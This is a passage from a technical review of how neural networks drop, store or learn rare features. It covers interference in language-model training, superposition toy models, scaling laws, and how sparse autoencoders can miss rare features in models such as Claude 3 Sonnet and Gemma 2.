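They also looked for the features the models use. In a model that had learned the comparison task, they found a single direction in the first layer's activations that encodes the hidden order of the tokens. Replacing the value along this direction with the value from another example changed the answer as predicted in 96% of cases. For modular addition, they counted the periodic components that networks are known to use for this arithmetic. Larger models and models that saw the task more often in training developed these features faster, and models with more of them scored better on the test examples.

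The test of features across model sizes used a frequency of 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ for the comparison task. At that frequency, larger models only learned faster, so the result can't show that small models lack room for the features.

The evidence for interference comes from comparing gradients. The researchers injected 100 comparison examples every 100 batches and examined the first-layer neurons that mattered most for the task. At each step, they measured the cosine similarity between the gradient direction that would best improve the task and the gradient from the actual batch (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). On injection steps, the similarity was 0.08 ± 0.02 in the 1-billion model and 0.04 ± 0.04 in the 300-million model. In the 20-million model, it varied widely from batch to batch.

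They then separated out the part of the gradient that came from ordinary text. Its similarity to the task direction was 0.10 ± 0.09 in the 20-million-parameter model and 0.00008 ± 0.02 in the 1-billion-parameter model. Ordinary text thus moves the small model's task neurons along the task direction almost at random, and barely moves the larger model's. A positive average similarity would help the task slightly, so any harm must come from the variation around that average.

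Some of this difference would appear between any two networks of these widths. Random directions are closer to right angles in higher dimensions, and their typical similarity falls with the square root of the number of dimensions. Each neuron in the first layer has 192 inputs in the small model and 2,048 in the large one, which would shrink the swings about threefold if the researchers compared equal numbers of neurons. The measured swings shrank about fourfold. Width alone may therefore explain most of the drop in interference, without the larger model having to master the common tasks first.

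### Lack of room, slow learning or training history

Two other common explanations for why larger networks learn more are that a small network can't represent the solution to a hard task, and that a small network needs more examples to find the solution. Huang and colleagues regard both as complementary to their own account.

Limits on what a small network can represent do not fully explain which tasks it loses. In the linear model, networks could learn each task on its own and lost a task only when others competed with it. In the language models, small models failed to learn a comparison task at a low frequency but could learn the same task at a higher one.

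It is harder to rule out that the small models just needed more data. Huang and colleagues argue from the Chinchilla scaling law that more data can't always make up for size, but they use this only as motivation, because a power law fitted to finite runs may not hold in the limit. The levelling-off at one example per batch is better evidence, but it could also be a long plateau before further learning, like those in Saxe and colleagues' linear networks. Huang and colleagues checked for this with a run ten times longer, but only in the linear model. They acknowledge that they did not test larger or heavily overtrained language models, or more extreme frequencies. In the language models they varied frequency but not complexity, which is hard to define for natural tasks.

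No one seems to have replicated the OLMo experiments yet, but several studies address parts of the argument. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, kept the model size at 163 million parameters and varied how often a task appeared in training. The model had to say which of two countries is larger, and sentences with the answer made up 0%, 0.01%, 0.1% or 1% of the 1.1 billion training tokens. At 0.1% and above, it learned to compare areas. At lower frequencies, it first tended to choose the country it had seen more often, then settled on always choosing the one in a particular position, such as the first.

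This fits the idea of a minimum frequency for a given network size, although each model made only two passes through the data. At 0.01%, the task sentences came to about 110,000 tokens, so longer training might have been enough for the models to learn the task. Jing Huang, who co-wrote the paper, also led the OLMo study, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, found that training history can stop a small network from learning a task it has room for. They trained image classifiers for 30,000 steps on pictures with random labels, then for 120,000 steps mostly on the real task. Small classifiers ended up less accurate than classifiers of the same size trained on the real task from the start, but the gap nearly vanished in wide ones. The early training did this damage even though the networks had mostly lost the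 random labels by the end. Small networks also reused more of the same units for both tasks, which supports the view that sharing parameters is the problem. However, early training hinders later learning here, whereas later updates erase earlier learning in Huang and colleagues' loop.

Harwani and Zheng also report weaker evidence of the effect in language models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters. Models that spent the first half of training on code, mathematics, German or Finnish had a higher final loss on English than models that started with English, but the models that started with English also saw more than twice as much of it. The 1-billion-parameter model trained on only about 1.4 billion bytes of text in total, so a shortage of English data may explain much of the gap.

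In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested how spare capacity affects forgetting. They trained a 6-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, about 17,000 per parameter, and then tried to improve its Spanish. It improved only by getting worse at English, even when they added a penalty for changing its earlier predictions. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter improved its Spanish without getting worse at English. Among models with the same loss before the new training, larger ones forgot less, which is consistent with Huang and colleagues' account. But the penalty reduced forgetting much more than extra size did. A small network with spare capacity may therefore keep a rare skill if training keeps rewarding it.

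Larger models do not always forget less. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) reports that in studies that trained models on one new task after another, larger models forgot more severely between 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. One possible explanation is that Marek and colleagues compared models with equal initial losses. Studies that compare models of different quality could get a different result, since a better model has more performance to lose.

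The critical width depends on the encoder being linear, because a linear encoder can fully preserve at most one feature per unit. Networks with nonlinear layers can store more features than they have units by letting the features overlap, so they might keep a rare feature at a width where the linear model has to drop it. The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills* mentions a rival account, by a team at MIT, that explains scaling laws by this overlapping storage.

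## Superposition and whether rare features are dropped or stored

In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. The overlap causes interference, so whether the network keeps a rare feature depends on whether the interference adds more to the loss than leaving the feature out would.

### A toy model of overlapping storage

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this trade-off in a network so small that they could choose the features themselves. Most later theory starts from their model. The input is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Feature i is 0 with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, so its use frequency is p = 1 − S. The network compresses the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then rebuilds it:

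h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction that stores feature i. The biases b are adjustable offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The loss is the sum of the squared errors on all features, each multiplied by an importance Iᵢ, which corresponds to the gain in utility. Frequency and importance are set separately, so researchers can make a feature rare without making it unimportant.

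Without the ReLU, the loss has roughly two parts:

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)².

The first part of the loss falls as the network stores more features at full length. The second part is the interference between features whose directions are not at right angles. In this linear network, storing more than m features never gives a lower loss, which agrees with Huang and colleagues' ranking.

When only one feature is active, the ReLU removes the interference from negative overlaps by turning the false negative outputs into zero. A slightly negative bias lets it do the same for small positive overlaps. Interference then matters mainly when several features are active at once, which happens less often when features are rarer.

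Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When every feature was always active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. At a frequency of 0.2, it stored the four most important as two antipodal pairs, each made of two opposite directions, and dropped the fifth. At 0.1, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring corners overlap by about 0.31, so a feature at full strength would produce an output of about 0.31 for each of its neighbours if the bias didn't remove the error. Tests with 20 features in 5 dimensions and 80 in 20 showed a similar progression.

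Researchers from Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI replicated parts of these results. Elhage and colleagues expect superposition to occur in real networks too, but are much less sure that the tidy geometry will. One of their arguments for superposition is that language models can give facts about people whose names each probably make up less than one in a million tokens, and there are presumably more such people than a model has neurons.

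### Two features in one dimension

The effect of frequency can be seen in the smallest case, a network with one dimension for two independent features that have frequencies p₁ and p₂. If it stores them with weights +1 and −1 and zero bias, then h = x₁ − x₂ and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

If only one feature is active, both outputs are correct. If both are active, the larger value comes out too low by the amount of the smaller one, and the smaller comes out as zero. Each output is therefore wrong by min(x₁, x₂), and the square of this minimum averages 1/6 for two values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both features are active in a share p₁p₂ of the examples, so storing both costs

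(I₁ + I₂)p₁p₂/6.

If the network drops feature 2, it outputs zero for that feature every time. The average of x₂² when the feature is active is 1/3, so the cost is

I₂p₂/3.

Storing both is cheaper when

(I₁ + I₂)p₁ < 2I₂.

The frequency of feature 2 cancels out because dropping the feature adds loss only when it is active, and so does the interference from storing it. Both losses shrink together as the feature becomes rarer, so the same condition determines whether the network stores a feature that occurs once in a million examples or one that occurs once in ten. If the two features are equally important, the condition for storing feature 2 is p₁ < 1. If feature 1 has a frequency of 0.1, the network should drop feature 2 only if it is less than about 1/19 as important.

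The table takes p₁ = 0.1, p₂ = 0.001 and equal importances of 1. The worst-case loss adds up the errors on both features.

| Choice | Expected loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| store both | 0.000033 | 2 |
| drop the rare feature | 0.00033 | 1 |
| drop the common feature | 0.033 | 1 |

A linear encoder with one unit would drop the rare feature, since its utility is a hundredth of the other's. With the ReLU, storing both features in superposition cuts the expected loss tenfold but makes the worst case worse. On the rare inputs where both are at full strength, h is zero and the network loses both, whereas dropping the rare feature would have kept the common one intact. For related reasons, Elhage and colleagues' networks became more than three times as vulnerable to small, deliberately harmful changes to the input when superposition formed.

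The weights +1 and −1 are a simplification. Tom McGrath, then at DeepMind, found an exact solution for the two-feature case without a bias. When both features are common and important, the best weights can be about 0.71 for each, which makes the features indistinguishable. He also found settings where the loss has two separate minima and training is more likely to reach the worse one. So even if a calculation for claim C shows that the best network stores a rare feature, gradient descent may not find that network.

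### When many features compete

One dimension has only two directions, so a third feature cannot have one to itself. Suppose the network keeps two of three equally important features as an antipodal pair. If it drops feature k and keeps i and j, the expected loss is (pᵢpⱼ + pₖ)/3, which is always smallest when k is the rarest. With frequencies of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01, the loss is 0.005 if the network drops the rarest feature and 0.0335 if it drops the most common. The rare feature's frequency matters again because keeping it now means dropping another feature, and the loss from dropping that one does not shrink as the rare feature becomes rarer.

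Elhage and colleagues saw the same effect in the pentagon, where five features share two dimensions. They gave all five features equal importance and a frequency of 0.05, then made one of them rarer. Its neighbours moved closer to it. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement switched abruptly to two antipodal pairs, with the rare feature mapped to zero. Keeping five directions in two dimensions makes the common features overlap their neighbours, which adds to the loss whenever one of them is active. Storing the rare feature reduces the loss only when that feature is active.

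Gradient descent often got stuck in the wrong arrangement here, so the researchers had to train each network several times and keep the best one. In a single run, a network might therefore drop a feature it had room for, or keep one it would do better without.

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, put these cases into one rule. They define the capacity of a feature as the share of a dimension that it gets:

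Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)².

A feature with a dimension to itself has capacity 1, two features stored as opposite vectors of equal length have capacity 1/2 each, and a dropped feature has capacity 0. The capacities add up to at most the number of dimensions. If extra capacity never raises the loss, the network with the lowest loss divides capacity so that a little more would reduce the loss at the same rate, λ, for every feature that shares a dimension. A feature gets no capacity if even the first small amount would reduce the loss at a rate below λ, and a full dimension if the last small amount still reduces it at a rate above λ.

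Huang and colleagues' ranking is the special case in which each unit of capacity given to a feature reduces the loss by the same amount, the feature's utility. In general, λ acts as a threshold for how much a unit of capacity must reduce the loss, and it depends on all the features together. A rare feature reduces the loss only a little in total, so it may fall below the threshold when many other features could use the same capacity.

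Whether features share dimensions depends on how much each increase in a feature's capacity reduces the loss. Scherlis and colleagues showed this for a network that squares its inputs. If features are common, each increase helps more than the one before, and the loss is lowest when each feature gets a full dimension or none. If features are rare, each increase helps less than the one before, and sharing dimensions gives a lower loss. The boundary between these cases depends on the kurtosis k, which is high when most of a feature's variation comes from occasional large values. A feature shares a dimension if its importance is between 2λ/(k − 1) and λ.

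For a feature that is nonzero with frequency p, and spread evenly on both sides of zero when it is nonzero, k = 1.8/p. At a frequency of 0.6 the range has no width, so no features share. At 0.1 the most important feature in the range is 8.5 times as important as the least, and at 0.01 it is about 90 times as important. Features below the range are still dropped. The model rescales all features to the same variance, so if a feature is rare but no stronger when it appears, its importance falls in proportion to its frequency. A feature much rarer than the rest is therefore still at a disadvantage, even though sharing is easier when all features are rare.

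The exact boundaries depend on the network. With six features in three dimensions, a feature in Elhage and colleagues' model can share its dimension even when it is orders of magnitude more important than the others. This doesn't happen in the squaring model.

To respond to a rare condition, a network must also compute with a feature, not just store it. Elhage and colleagues tested this by training networks with 40 ReLU neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. When features were common, each neuron served one feature. At a frequency of about 0.03, a few neurons handled many of the less important features, while most of the others still served one each. At 0.001, every neuron served many features. The networks could therefore do some computation in superposition, although taking an absolute value is much simpler than most skills.

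### Weak and strong superposition

These small cases don't show what happens to the total loss when a network has thousands of features with very unequal frequencies. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) studied this in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, using a version of the toy model in which all features are equally important, the i-th feature's frequency is proportional to i^(−a), and an average of one feature is active in each input.

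Weight decay set the amount of superposition in these experiments. With ordinary weight decay, mostly the frequent features kept their directions. Negative weight decay instead pushed every feature's vector towards length 1, so even very rare features kept a direction.

The networks with ordinary weight decay were in weak superposition: they stored roughly as many features as they had dimensions and dropped the rest. Their loss was close to the total frequency of the dropped features times the average squared value of an active feature. If feature frequencies follow a power law with exponent a above 1, and the network keeps the m most frequent features, the loss falls as m^(−(a−1)). The quanta model has the same law, with quanta in place of dimensions. The loss followed a power law only when the frequencies did. The actual losses were slightly above the prediction because the networks did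 not keep exactly the most frequent features.

With the negative setting, the networks were in strong superposition, which means that they stored all the features and that the loss came from interference. For n directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the largest overlap must be at least

√((n − m)/(m(n − 1))),

which is about 1/√m when n is much larger than m. The cost of interference is proportional to the square of the overlap, so it falls as 1/m. Doubling the width then halves the loss. With a = 1.2 and a very long list of features, doubling the width under weak superposition would reduce the loss by only 13%.

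Frequency still mattered under strong superposition, because frequent features got longer directions with smaller overlaps. About m²/2 features could be stored this way, or 5,000 at a width of 100. Rarer features had shorter directions and larger overlaps, so the network stored them less cleanly. When frequencies fell off steeply, with a above about 1.5, the loss fell faster than 1/m, with an exponent of about 2(a − 1). The researchers found this exponent experimentally and did not derive it.

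In weak superposition, a larger network adds the next most frequent features, as in claim B. In strong superposition, a smaller network already stores the rare features, and a larger one stores them with less noise. Someone who tests only whether a network passes a threshold on a rare skill could mistake the second case for the first, because a feature that was stored but too noisy to use would seem to appear at a certain width.

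The experiments do not show which regime ordinary training produces, because they used negative weight decay. This directly prevents the network from dropping features, so it partly guarantees the finding that every feature has a direction. Among networks of the same width, those with more superposition had lower loss, so storing rare features usually lowered the average loss too. Positive weight decay kept the other networks from reaching this solution, which agrees with the finding that weight decay disproportionately hurts rare tokens in language models.

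The evidence from real models is indirect. The researchers examined four families of language models, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, and treated each vocabulary token as a feature. The tokens' vectors in the last layer overlapped by roughly the expected 1/√m, where m is the model's width. Apart from a component that does not depend on model size, the loss fell as a power of width with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1.

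They also inferred an exponent of 0.88 for Chinchilla from a parameter exponent of 0.35 and the relation between width and parameter count. The parameter exponent of 0.46 that Huang and colleagues quote for the same study would give about 1.16. Both results are near 1, so the check does not distinguish finely between theories.

Tokens are also the easiest features to store. A vocabulary has tens of thousands of them, while a model with a width of 1,000 could give about 500,000 features a favoured position. If a model also needs directions for millions of rarer concepts, many of those may not get such a position. The researchers left out losses from processing text rather than storing features, though they expect these to matter, especially in very large models.

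### How wide a network must be to store everything

Width alone can determine whether a network drops features. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) found this in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, using 10,000 features of equal frequency and importance. With about 50 features active per input, narrow networks stored some features as directions of similar length and gave the rest almost zero length. Wider networks stored more of the features, and sufficiently wide ones stored them all.

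The researchers estimated the critical width, m*, by comparing the cost of dropping a feature with the cost of storing it. The cost of dropping does not depend on the width, while the cost of interference falls as the network gets wider. If Ē is the average number of active features per input, the two become comparable at

m* ~ Ē log(n/Ē),

up to a constant factor. For 10,000 features with 50 active at a time, the right-hand side is about 265. Doubling the number of possible features raises it to about 300, while doubling the number that are active at once raises it to about 460. The length of the list therefore matters much less than how crowded each input is. Elhage and colleagues had reached a bound of the same form using mathematical results on recovering sparse signals from few measurements.

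Above the critical width, the network still stores features with errors. The loss falls with width m as 1/m and grows roughly with the square of the number of active features. Below the critical width, most of the loss comes from the dropped features, so it grows only in proportion to their number and changes slowly with width.

Since all the features were identical, frequency could not have determined which ones the narrow networks dropped. The random starting weights probably did. A missing feature is therefore not necessarily rare, and two networks trained on the same data may lack different features.

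The next experiments used features with power-law frequencies. Narrow networks were more likely to store the more frequent features, and storing every feature took a wider network than it did with equal frequencies. Claim C predicts this order, but the order applies only below the critical width. The total loss was lower than with equal frequencies because the network could use its capacity for the most frequent features. The experiments covered only moderately unequal frequencies, so the result may not hold for the steepest distributions.

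### Learning in parallel

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* that superposition can also change the order in which a network learns. Their network receives 1,024 features, where the i-th feature has a frequency proportional to i^(−a), and has to output the i-th feature multiplied by i^(−b). They trained it with plain gradient descent on random batches.

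In the version without superposition, every feature has its own dimension. The network is then a single layer of weights, which learns each feature at a speed proportional to its frequency. After t steps it has learned the features up to a rank of about t^(1/a). The loss from those beyond that rank is proportional to the sum of i^(−(a+2b)), so it falls as a power of t with exponent

(a + 2b − 1)/a.

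When b = 0, this is the quanta model's exponent for training steps. The experiments matched the formula closely, and the features were learned one after another, as in claim A.

In the other version, a fixed random matrix first compresses the 1,024 features into a smaller number K, such as 128, 256 or 512. The network trains a K-by-K matrix and a set of biases, and the same random matrix and a ReLU turn the result back into 1,024 outputs. In the middle of training, the loss fell with an exponent of about 1, whatever the values of a, b and K. The losses on the single features fell together instead of one by one. With a = 1.1 and b = 0, halving the loss multiplies the number of training steps by about 2 at this exponent, compared with about 2,000 at the old exponent of 0.09. The faster fall ends when the network reaches the limit set by K.

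The speed-up from superposition varies more than the new exponent does. When b = 0.5, the formula without superposition already gives an exponent of exactly 1 for every value of a, so superposition does not produce a faster power law. The reported tenfold improvement is in the exponent, and it comes from a case where learning without superposition is particularly slow.

They also did not derive the exponent of 1. They analysed two simplified versions without the ReLU, which helped explain why mixing features evens out the speed of learning, but the exponent appeared only with the ReLU and biases. The network without superposition had no ReLU or biases, so it differed from the network with superposition in more than the amount of overlap.

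The task may partly explain why the features are learned in parallel. When b = 0, the right output is a copy of the input, so every feature needs the same operation. Once training on the common features has made the K-by-K matrix pass signals through unchanged in most directions, it does the same for rare features that use those directions. Skills with less in common would benefit much less from each other's training. In experiments in *Physics of Skill Learning*, where two tasks needed different computations, sharing parameters under Adam delayed learning of the rarer task.

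The random matrix is also fixed, so the network cannot give frequent features better directions, whereas Liu, Liu and Gore's networks did. In a network that learns its own directions, frequent features could still have an early advantage.

These results limit claim A to networks that learn features more or less separately, or whose features interfere in a way that favours common ones. They do not refute it for language models. Wang et al. and Chang et al. found that language models learn frequent tokens earlier, even though the tokens' vectors overlap. If strong superposition made all learning parallel, that order should have disappeared. A useful test would track a rare and a common feature in a network that learns its own feature directions, under both plain gradient descent and Adam, while varying only the width.

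### Features that occur together

The calculations so far assume that features occur independently, but in text and most other data they do not. Elhage and colleagues found that if two features never occur together, training tends to give them opposite directions. In the greenhouse, a hot day and a frost day never coincide, so a controller could store both in one number, positive for heat and negative for frost, without interference, however rare frost is.

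Features that occur together are harder to store. The networks put them at right angles if there was room and side by side otherwise. If there was too little room even for that, a network merged each pair into a single direction that stored their sum and lost their difference. In a test with three correlated pairs in two dimensions, no pair merged at frequencies below about 0.05, and all three merged once the frequency reached about 0.25. A network can therefore keep correlated features apart more easily when they are rare.

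Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, showed that overlap between correlated features can also make a network's output more accurate. They used the same kind of network to store which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage of Wikipedia text. Words that tend to appear together got similar directions, so "December" in a passage raises the output for "Christmas". The directions for the months formed a circle, as researchers have also found in language models.

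This arrangement was most prominent when the network was narrow or trained with weight decay. Storing 10,000 words separately requires directions with a total squared length of about 10,000. Storing only the 1,000 main patterns of co-occurrence requires about 1,000, so weight decay favours the patterns. In a smaller test with 12 features whose correlations formed a circle, the network followed the circle when it had fewer than 6 dimensions. With 6 to 10 dimensions, it stored the features in antipodal pairs, and with 12, it gave each feature its own dimension.

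The same mechanism could help a narrow network with rare words, since the network could partly rebuild a rare word from the common words around it. But the rebuilt value depends on which words usually appear with the rare one. Prieto and colleagues note that interference will help less on new data if the correlations differ from those in training.

Merging features can cause large errors. Suppose every frost day in the training data had a clear sky, and the controller stored only the sum of the two features. With a weight of about 0.71 on each, it outputs the average of their values for both. For a full frost under a clear sky, it correctly outputs 1 and 1. For a full frost under thick cloud, it outputs 0.5 for frost and 0.5 for clear sky. The training loss didn't reflect this error because the case never occurred in the data.

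## Rare features in sparse autoencoders

In a toy model, researchers choose the features, so they can see which ones the network drops. A language model's features aren't known in advance, so researchers have to look for them in its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer. Because of superposition, a single number usually mixes several features, so researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to separate them.

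### The objective and its second filter

An SAE takes the activation vector x that the model computes for one token at one layer. It calculates the activations fᵢ of a large number of latents, usually many more than x has entries, and then rebuilds the vector from them:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ), x′ = b₀ + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ.

The vector dᵢ is the direction of latent i and has length 1. Training adjusts the directions, weights and offsets to minimise

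E[‖x − x′‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ],

where E is the average over tokens. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, so only a few latents are active on any one token, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. A TopK SAE has no penalty and instead sets all but the k largest latent activations to zero. (Many papers call the latents "features", which makes it easy to confuse them with the model's own features.)

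This objective is also an expected loss, so an SAE filters features by frequency a second time, after the model's own training has already done so. Suppose a feature is present on a share p of tokens, with strength a, in a direction at right angles to all the others. Without a latent, it adds pa² to the loss. With its own latent, the best activation is a − λ/2, and the saving is

p(a − λ/2)².

A feature also has a utility for the sparse autoencoder, but the gain depends on how large the feature is in the activations, not on how much it helps the model predict text. A rare feature may therefore be useful enough for the model to keep but reduce the autoencoder's loss too little to get a latent.

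Suppose the greenhouse controller handles all three kinds of day and represents each with a feature of the same strength. An SAE with two latents does best with one for mild days and one for hot days. Someone reading its dictionary would find no sign of frost, although the controller handles frost perfectly.

When a concept has no latent, there are three possible reasons:

- The model lacks the feature.
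- The model has the feature, and the SAE misses it.
- The model has the feature, and the SAE represents it through latents for other things.

### Frequency and dictionary size

The best-known measurements come from Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. From the smallest SAE to the largest, 2%, 35% and 65% of latents were dead, meaning they did not activate on any of 10 million sample tokens. This left roughly 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million live latents.

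Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. So the SAE had either missed the rest or represented them some other way.

They then compared frequency with coverage for chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, using 100 to 200 concepts of each kind. To check whether a concept had a latent, they gave the model text that named the concept, took the five most active latents and had a human rater judge whether any was specifically about it. They measured frequency by counting the concept's name in text similar to the SAE's training data. This overcounts some concepts whose names have other meanings, such as the element lead.

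The chance that a concept had its own latent rose with its frequency along an S-shaped curve. In all three SAEs, the chance passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents (for the largest SAE, one divided by that number is about one in 12 million tokens). By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary of about a billion live latents. Such a rule would result if concept frequencies followed Zipf's law with exponent 1, since the N-th most common concept would then have a frequency proportional to 1/N.

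Sonnet and the SAEs were trained on similar text, so Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether what mattered was a concept's frequency in Sonnet's training text or in the SAEs'. But the threshold differed about twelvefold between dictionaries trained on the same model, so Sonnet must have had many concepts that the smaller dictionaries failed to capture. Part of the gap may come from how the researchers counted dead latents. A latent that activates on one token in 100 million has a 90% chance of not activating in a sample of 10 million tokens, so it would probably count as dead.

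SAEs also learn rare features more slowly, as in claim A. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark of artificial activations with known features, notes that very rare features are hard to learn and very frequent ones dominate the reconstruction loss. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) estimates the delay for K features whose frequencies follow a power law with exponent α. In a simplified version of training with Adam, the fastest and slowest directions differ in speed by a factor of at least K^(α/2), which is 128 for 16,384 features and α = 1. Natural-gradient training, which rescales the updates, removes the difference under the theorem's assumptions. An ordinary SAE may therefore miss a rare feature because training stopped too early, even if it has room for that feature.

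Some latents in a larger dictionary capture information that a smaller one misses. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, took latents from an SAE with 65,536 latents and added them to one with 4,096. Reconstruction improved in 73.8% of cases. It got worse in 21.2%, because the smaller SAE already covered the same information. The test doesn't show whether the new latents represented rare features or finer detail about common ones.

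### When extra latents go to common features

Finer detail can take up a lot of latents. The smallest SAE for Sonnet had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, asked when this could leave rare features undiscovered. They adapted Brill's model of how a network divides its capacity. If nᵢ latents go to feature i, the expected loss is

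L = Σᵢ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ), with n₁ + n₂ + … = N.

Suppose first that every feature is either absent or present at a fixed strength. One latent is then enough to represent each feature, and more don't help, so the best SAE with N latents gives one to each of the N most frequent features. This is the quanta model with features in place of quanta, so if the frequency pᵢ of the i-th most frequent feature is proportional to i^(−(1+α)), the reducible loss again falls as N^(−α).

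Some features have several dimensions, such as a position on a circle, and these are called feature manifolds. When the researchers trained SAEs on points from a circle, the loss kept falling slightly as they added latents, because each latent could cover a shorter arc and activate less often. They call this tiling. If the loss on every feature falls as n^(−β), one more latent on feature i saves about βpᵢnᵢ^(−(1+β)). The best SAE makes this saving equal across features, so nᵢ is proportional to i^(−γ), where γ = (1+α)/(1+β). The outcome depends on which of α and β is larger:

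| | α < β | β < α |
|---|---|---|
| Features discovered | grow as N | grow as N^((1+β)/(1+α)) |
| Loss | falls as N^(−α) | falls as N^(−β) |

When β is smaller than α, tiling a common manifold keeps reducing the loss more than learning a new rare feature would, and the share of latents that discover features shrinks towards zero as the SAE grows. A single manifold can cause this. In a simulation with α = 0.5 and β much smaller than α, only the most frequent feature was a manifold, yet an SAE with 100 million latents discovered just 3 million features. Setting β = 0.05 gives about this number, because with nearly 100 million latents on the manifold, adding one more reduces the loss as much as adding a latent for the feature at rank 2.9 million. The loss still falls as a power law, so the problem would not be visible from the scaling curve alone.

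Nobody knows α or β for real SAEs, so whether they are in this regime is unresolved. To estimate α, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath sorted the latents of two SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models by how often they activate, and found slopes of −0.74 and −0.57. They interpreted these as an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But if frequency falls as i^(−(1+α)), the slopes imply a negative α, which the model does not allow. Tiling would also flatten the curve, because it divides a common feature among many latents that each activate less often. A more speculative estimate, from the scaling exponents of language models, puts α between 0.07 and 0.34.

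The value of β depends on the shape of the manifold. For points on the surface of a sphere with 6 to 8 dimensions, β was about 0.05, below all of those positive estimates of α. But on such a surface the feature always has the same strength. When the strength varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension, so more tiling brought no benefit. The researchers consider varying strength more realistic and regard this result as probably the best argument that manifolds are not a serious problem.

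Heavy tiling should also leave many latents with almost the same direction. In the Gemma SAEs examined, few latents had such a close neighbour. In one of these SAEs, those neighbours were dead latents, so the pairs were not tiling anything. An SAE for Inception-v1, an image classifier, had many more near-identical pairs, but these could be duplicates.

### Features folded into other latents

A rare feature can also end up inside a latent for something else. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) distinguishes two ways this happens, absorption and hedging.

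Absorption comes from the sparsity penalty. Every mention of New York is also a mention of a US city, and the penalty is smaller when one latent activates instead of two. The New York latent therefore also represents "US city", and the latent for US cities stops activating on New York. The specific feature has its own latent, but the general feature's latent has unexplained gaps in when it activates. Absorption gets worse as the dictionary grows.

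Rare features do not seem more prone to absorption, though the evidence is limited. *C²R* (2026) compared 26 features for the first letter of a word in Gemma 2 2B. Rare letters such as Q, J and X had absorption rates below 0.1, no higher than those of common letters. But the test was meant to check the paper's own method for reducing absorption and apparently used that method, so ordinary SAEs may behave differently.

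Hedging occurs when the dictionary is too small. The researchers trained an SAE with a single latent on two features. Feature 1 was present on 25% of inputs, and feature 2 occurred only on a fifth of those inputs. The latent should have represented feature 1 alone, but it learned a mixture with about a quarter as much weight on feature 2 as on feature 1, because the mixture gives a lower reconstruction error. When the two features tended not to occur together, the latent included some of feature 2 with a negative sign.

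Hedging barely distorts a common latent when the other feature is rare. Without a penalty or an offset, the best single direction is the main axis of variation in the data. For the frequencies above, this direction gives feature 2 a weight of 0.24 relative to feature 1, which matches the experiment. If feature 2 accompanies feature 1 only 1% of the time, the weight drops to about 0.01. The SAE has then effectively missed feature 2, although traces of thousands of such features may together make a latent noisy.

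To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE, added 64 latents and continued training. If the old latents contained parts of the features that the new latents captured, they should shift along the new latents' directions. They shifted this way at every width tested, from 128 to 65,536 latents, and most strongly at 4,096 and below. Making a dictionary smaller to avoid absorption therefore increases hedging.

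The limit on the number of active latents causes errors too. In BatchTopK SAEs, which apply the TopK limit across a batch of tokens, a very low limit increased hedging, though much less than a small dictionary did. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) studied a TopK SAE for GPT-2 with 12,288 latents and a limit of 128. It found that the loss of reliability was concentrated in rare latents and linked it to crowding at the cutoff, where many latents have activations close to the 128th largest and a small change in the text can decide which ones stay on. A rare concept's latent may then often fail to activate when the concept is present.

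### Dark matter

Even large SAEs leave part of each activation unexplained, which researchers call dark matter. If it consisted only of rare features without a latent, larger dictionaries should shrink it towards zero.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark tested this on SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). They split the error into a part that a linear function of the activation can predict and a nonlinear part. Features the SAE has not learned should mostly be in the linear part, because a linear function can compute how strongly an activation points in a missing direction. Depending on the SAE, the linear part accounted for 15% to 72% of the variance in the error.

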